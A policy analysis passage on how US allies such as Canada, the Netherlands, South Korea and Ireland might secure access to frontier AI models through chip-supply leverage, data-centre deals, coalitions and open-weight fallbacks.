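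The economist Albert Hirschman similarly argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country has power over a trading partner that would lose more if the trade stopped. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, but Bulgaria bought only about 1% of Germany's. Germany also paid more than other buyers, which made it harder for Bulgarians to sell elsewhere. A Canadian bank that builds its systems around a cheap American model may also find it hard to switch.

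Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Payments, data and components often pass through a few hubs, and a government with legal power over a hub can watch the traffic or cut others off. In 2012 SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions that Washington had pushed for. *The Compute Hierarchy*, from TRENDS, applies the idea to AI, where three American companies have well over 60% of the global cloud market and Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips.

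### How replaceable each asset is

An ally's asset gives it leverage only while the leader can't get the same thing elsewhere. The table gives rough estimates of how long the United States would need to replace most of the supply.

| Asset | Alternatives for the United States | Time to replace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | None for the most advanced type | A decade or more | They contain American parts |
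| Taiwanese chips | Samsung, Intel, TSMC's own plants in Arizona | Several years | Taiwan needs American military help |
| Korean memory chips | Micron, an American company | Two to four years | American firms are the main customers |
| Japanese chip materials | Chemical firms elsewhere | One to five years | Buyers develop substitutes after a cut-off |
| Canadian power and minerals | American power plants, other countries' mines | Months for most power, years for some minerals | Canada depends on the American market |
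| Sites for data centres | Other countries and American states | One to two years | Many places compete |
| Large consumer markets | Other customers | Little time while computing capacity is scarce | The United States can retaliate with tariffs |
| Military bases | Bases in nearby countries | Many years | The bases also protect the host |

The Dutch company ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in the world. These machines print the smallest circuit patterns onto silicon, and each light source alone has more than 450,000 components. Chinese chipmakers still make small numbers of near-frontier chips with ASML's older immersion machines, at higher cost, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

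Using an asset to put pressure on other countries can destroy its value. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers (Bennett School, University of Cambridge, 2026). Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers.

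Japan's overall position is still unusually broad. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covers 103 goods that AI relies on, from chip equipment to optical instruments. It counts a country as specialised in a good if that good makes up a larger share of the country's exports than of world exports. Japan specialised in 64 of them in 2023, compared with 53 for the United States, 52 for Taiwan and 40 for South Korea. But many of these goods have uses outside AI, and exporting a lot of something doesn't make it hard to replace. South Korea's 40 include memory chips, which probably give it more leverage than Japan gets from most of its 64.

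Canada's electricity exports give it less leverage than it may seem, because they meet under 1% of American demand. In March 2025 Ontario added a 25% surcharge to the power it sells to Minnesota, Michigan and New York, but suspended it the next day, after President Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium to 50%. Minerals are more promising, because the main alternative supplier is often China. *AI's Economic Winners* (Patterson, 2026) uses China's dominance of critical minerals as an example of how a country can gain leverage from one key input.

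A large market gives an ally less bargaining power when AI companies are short of computing capacity. If a company has more customers than it can serve, losing its Belgian customers costs it little, because it can sell the same capacity to someone else. If the shortage ended, the EU's customers would be very hard to replace.

Leicht suggests that allies with military bases or key exports might get a stable deal on AI without building data centres. Bases are the hardest asset to value. The United States would need years to replace its bases in Japan, but Japan relies on them for its own defence, so a threat to close them would be hard to believe.

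### The dispute over Dutch machines

The longest public test of an ally's leverage over chips is the dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over selling ASML's immersion machines to China. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan reconstructs the dispute from interviews with former senior officials on both sides.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of chip-making equipment to China and asked its allies to do the same. In January 2023 the United States and the Netherlands made an unpublished deal to limit Dutch sales, and in June the Dutch government began to require export licences for ASML's most precise immersion machines. But it granted licences for shipments until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

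In October 2023 Washington also claimed control over some less precise machines that ASML built in the Netherlands, if they contained any American parts. In January 2024 the Dutch government revoked some licences it had granted. That September it adopted matching rules for the less precise machines, which returned the licensing decisions to The Hague.

The Dutch delayed the restrictions for a time but couldn't prevent them. They agreed to controls they wouldn't have imposed on that timetable by themselves, although 70% of ASML's immersion machine sales in 2024 were to China. Dylan found that none of the former American officials gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances.

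The Dutch threat was weak because ASML needs the United States as much as the United States needs ASML. ASML's San Diego subsidiary makes the light source for the company's EUV machines, which ASML builds under an American government licence. Washington could also have retaliated through finance or defence. This matches the last row of the bargaining table. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that Washington also pressed for export controls on parts from German suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf.

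Dylan concludes that an ally has leverage only if it supplies an input the leading power can't easily replace, cutting off that input would hurt the leading power more than the ally, and the ally can withstand retaliation long enough. The Netherlands met only the first condition.

However, the dispute was about whether the Dutch could keep selling to China. Dutch officials never threatened to stop selling to American customers or TSMC, so the case doesn't show how Washington would have reacted to such a threat. A government trying to keep access to AI that its hospitals and banks rely on might also accept more harm than one protecting a company's export sales.

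### Hosting data centres

Allies that can't make chips may still be able to host data centres. American AI companies are short of computing capacity, and some American communities oppose new data centres. Leicht therefore recommends that allies offer sites, power or funding in return for guaranteed access to the best models.

A data centre brings in little local income for its price. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical one-gigawatt site that would cost tens of billions of dollars and employ 500 permanent staff. Its American parent company would cover the local subsidiary's $10 billion of yearly costs and pay 5% on top. The subsidiary would therefore make a profit of $500 million a year, which the host country would tax at 25%.

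| Yearly payment | Amount paid locally | Net gain to residents | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $50 million | $10 million | Staff paid $100,000 could earn $80,000 elsewhere |
| Electricity | $613 million | $175 million | Power sold for $70 a megawatt-hour costs $50 to generate |
| Corporate tax | $125 million | $125 million | None |
| Total | $788 million | $310 million | |

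Construction would also employ thousands of people for a year or two. But tax breaks or cheap power for the developer would quickly use up the $310 million. The host would tax only the subsidiary that runs the computers, and the AI company would report its main profits elsewhere.

Higher electricity prices could turn the gain into a loss. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, roughly 1.4% of what Canada generates but more than a quarter of what Ireland uses. If other customers in the host country use 100 terawatt-hours a year and the new demand raises the price by $4 a megawatt-hour, they would pay $400 million more, which exceeds the net gain in the table. The money would go to power companies, so residents as a group would lose little if the state owned those companies, as it does in Quebec, and more if foreign investors did.

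Hosts can ask the AI company to bear this cost. Anthropic pays rent for its new American data centres and covers the local electricity bill, while the Australian investment firm Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign fund GIC own the buildings (Dina 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). Canada's pension funds could similarly own data centres in Canada, which would keep the rent in the country.

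Guaranteed access to frontier models could be worth more than all the local income from wages, electricity and tax. Suppose an economy the size of Canada's has a 10% chance each year of having to use models four months behind the frontier for that year. At 2% growth, the delay would cost about 0.7% of its income. Insurance against that risk would be worth about $1.5 billion a year, almost five times the net gain in the table. Even a guarantee that worked only half the time would be worth more than the local income.

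In a July 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leicht set out how such a deal could work. A country would offer about a gigawatt within one to two years, at least as fast as a large American project. In return, the AI company would promise "access parity", so that any model on general sale in the United States would also be on sale in the host country. Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the American government, because a company that relies on foreign data centres has a reason to lobby Washington for exemptions.

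Existing deals show why Leicht is wary of governments. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States was supposed to bring data centres, but in December 2025 American negotiators raised food safety standards in the talks. OpenAI also backed out of its planned British site, citing copyright rules and energy prices. In Norway, Microsoft took over a project that OpenAI had helped launch. The United Arab Emirates got permission to import American chips for its data centres, but Leicht thinks it was in no position to ask for guaranteed access as well.

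The owner or its government could still switch the service off. The computers may be in Alberta, but the company in California controls the model and has to obey American orders, so it can't guarantee the host country access if Washington forbids it. By July 2026 the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

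Leicht responds that the June ban didn't break access parity, because Americans lost the models too. Leicht also expects that if a model is safe enough for any American firm to buy, Washington will have little security reason to keep it from allies. This is only partly reassuring, because the June order itself applied only to foreigners. Leicht argues more convincingly that a ban on foreign customers could hurt the United States if a host country responded by cutting the data centre's power.

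Host countries could strengthen the guarantee by writing their fallback into the contract. For example, Canada could insist on the right to rent a tenth of the chips at cost if the American company stopped serving Canadians. It could then run an open-weight model on them. Washington might object, but the chips would already be in Canada and could keep working.

### Securing American models and specialising

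Leicht sees data-centre deals as part of a broader strategy in which allies get the best American models, use them widely and specialise in things that will stay scarce as AI improves. For the Netherlands, that means lithography. Germany, Italy and Japan could specialise in advanced manufacturing, because someone still has to test and build the better drugs and robots that AI designs. Leicht would also make it easier for firms to change their workforce, and give people who lose their jobs generous temporary benefits and retraining.

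The case for this strategy is that most countries can't match American models, and protecting weaker domestic ones would hurt the firms that have to use them. A German machine maker with a worse model would have higher costs than its Japanese competitor. To keep it in business, the government might then have to protect the machinery market too, and eventually other markets across the economy.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can win is adapting frontier AI to government and industry. Forethought adds that wide use makes it more expensive for AI companies to cut off access. It suggests that governments also buy stakes in those companies.

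The competition economist Caffarra (2026) makes the main objection in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*. Caffarra argues that profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, that this power comes from having alternatives, and that a factory deeply integrated with one American model no longer has any. Integration would also expose the factory's processes, prices and trade secrets to the model. In the bargaining example, if integration cuts the ally's fallback from 20 to 0, its share drops from 35 to 25. If the leader also learns enough about the ally's industry to raise its own fallback to 60, the ally's share drops to 20.

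Caffarra points to Europe's experience with American app stores. Two stores deal with about two million apps, so losing any one app hardly affects a store, and the promised fair terms for developers didn't last. Caffarra also argues that no long-term contract would protect European firms. That seems too strong, since firms regularly enforce supply contracts in court, but a court can't make an American company supply a model that its government has banned.

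Forethought and Caffarra describe two effects of the same decision, and which is larger depends on the size of the country. If a country provides 2% of an AI company's revenue and relies on that company for half of its AI, a cut-off would hurt the country much more than the company. The EU as a whole would be in a stronger position than any of its members. Firms can also limit the damage by keeping their own data and tests, and by regularly running a second supplier's model on the same work. This costs something, but it preserves most of the benefit of using the best model.

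### Planning for four futures

The right strategy also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two co-authors sort the possible futures by the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium. In their Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. The United States can and does restrict its best systems, so an ally needs a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut that ally off. The table lists the four futures and what an ally needs most in each, according to the bargaining example.

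| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage: wide use of any good model | Tiered Access: a place among the trusted countries |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die: firms that can reorganise quickly | Chokepoint World: an input the leader can't replace |

When the premium is small, every ally has a good fallback without doing anything. A large premium weakens every ally's fallback, and allies without a valuable input have nothing to make up for it. For now, the premium is small for most businesses because open-weight models are close enough to the frontier. It is closer to large for banks and power companies defending themselves against hackers who use newer models.

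Winter-Levy et al. think that finding a chokepoint helps in almost every future and matters most in the most dangerous ones. They mention Taiwan, which started investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s. But Taiwan needed decades to become indispensable, and a government worried about AI may have only a few years. The Dutch case also shows that a chokepoint may bring income without much influence. A government without a chokepoint today should probably put most of its effort into adoption and a decent fallback, which take less time.

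### Acting together

Most allies are too small to resist American retaliation alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but that a group of them could keep a real choice of supplier. It recommends that they pool resources where scale matters, commit to buying from each other, and concentrate on industrial AI in regulated sectors. For example, French hospitals might buy Canadian software while Canadian hospitals bought French software. Software companies in both countries would then have a larger market than they have at home.

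Allies could also bargain together over supply chains. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* describes Judith Dada's proposal for a coalition with Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. The United States could find a way around one of these much more easily than around all of them, and would find it harder to punish six or seven allies at once.

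The main problem with bargaining as a group is that each member could do better by leaving. Suppose five allies would get 35 each if they bargained separately and 50 each if they bargained together. Washington would have to give up 75 more to the group than to the five separately. But it could offer one member 55 to leave, and if the coalition then fell apart, Washington would give up only 20 more. Leicht thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea are still fairly happy with their relationships with the United States, so they would be natural targets for such an offer.

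Binding commitments to buy from each other would make leaving more expensive, which is a good argument for the Brookings approach. Governments could also start with projects that don't threaten the United States. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada to put AI to use, which other allies could join later. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that Britain help organise such cooperation. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* finds that technology agreements between middle powers are increasing rapidly, though standing by a partner facing tariffs is much harder than signing an agreement.

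### Building a model or keeping a spare

A coalition could also build its own frontier model. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, for an independent company with the freedom of an American AI developer. The ideal members would be the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, which would together spend about 0.4% of their combined GDP each year. They would all pay at the start and couldn't get their money back, which would prevent them from leaving halfway.

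Leicht thinks a coalition project to build frontier AI is the only way for allies to be certain of having it, but doesn't expect it to happen. The project would need around 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, which the United States could refuse to sell, and probably American coding agents. In return, the coalition could offer a steady supply of chip-making equipment, or threaten to slow that supply. Leicht estimates that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. Leicht would support the project if the United States blocked data-centre deals with allies and if governments were willing to pay.

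A cheaper project could aim to stay a few months behind the frontier and release its models openly. Leicht doubts that Washington would welcome it, since any dangerous ability would reach everyone within months and American companies would have little time to profit from each model. Leicht adds that a follower learns partly by studying the leader's models, which it couldn't do if the leader stopped selling them. The project would also do little for a country that fears falling four months behind, since its models would lag by about that much.

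For most allies, a more realistic fallback is an existing open-weight model running on local computers. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that even a minimal fallback can turn "a hostage relationship into a negotiated and reversible one". In the bargaining example, raising the ally's fallback from 20 to 40 improves its deal by 10, so the improvement is worth paying up to 10 for, even if the ally never uses the fallback. Caffarra also favours open-weight models, arguing that they have come much closer to the frontier and that firms in Europe and the United States are adopting them.

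This plan relies mostly on Chinese companies, which could stop releasing open models. An ally would also need enough chips to run the models for its hospitals, banks and government.

*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from Forethought, argues that middle powers should be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses them the AI they need for their security. That possibility improves an ally's bargaining position even if it is never mentioned. Turning to China would be far more damaging for Japan or South Korea, which rely on the United States for protection against China and North Korea, than for a country without such threats nearby. Even hinting at it might lead Washington to remove a country from its list of trusted partners.

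### What suits each country

**Canada** is well placed to host data centres because it has a lot of electricity, large pension funds and a border with the United States, the main customer. It should sell access to its power and land on good terms and avoid threatening to cut them off. It sends about 70% of its exports to the United States, and Washington can retaliate in unrelated areas, as the withdrawal of Canada's digital services tax showed. Leicht expects that a joint model project would start with Canada and as much of Europe as possible.

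Ireland would be in a poor position if negotiations failed, because a few American companies pay so much of its tax. New data centres would help it less than they would help Canada, since existing ones already use more than a fifth of its metered electricity. Ireland's best source of bargaining power is the EU's market of 450 million people, but it has more to lose than other members if a dispute between the EU and Washington drives American companies away. Saving more of its corporation tax revenue would make it less vulnerable to that threat.

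ASML is worth more to the Netherlands as a source of income than as a means of pressure on other countries. It makes about 70 EUV machines a year, and Dylan thinks it could charge much more for them. Charging €50 million more per machine would bring in another €3.5 billion a year, of which the Dutch government could collect up to €0.9 billion in tax. If Dutch officials also want influence, they need Germany and Japan to back them, and they could offer to expand production in return for guaranteed supplies of chips and AI models.

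South Korea has the strongest mix of assets. It makes memory chips that American AI companies need, and it developed more notable AI models in 2025 than Britain, France or Canada. Its main weaknesses are its reliance on American troops and the risk that Micron expands. It should therefore soon offer long-term memory supply in exchange for long-term access to American models. To get the most restricted models, its firms will probably also have to meet American security standards, including on ties to China. The interviewer on the 80,000 Hours podcast cited a Wired report that the June ban was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a Korean company that American officials linked to China.

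An ally without a chokepoint, such as Portugal or New Zealand, has little to gain from threats. Chatham House notes that aligning with a superpower can give such a country advanced technology quickly and cheaply, but leaves it exposed if the relationship worsens. It should concentrate on using AI well and being able to change supplier. It could require government agencies to test a second model every few months, share a reserve of computers with its neighbours, and buy shares in AI companies through its pension funds. If it has spare electricity, it could also offer a data-centre site, but should expect to compete with dozens of other places.
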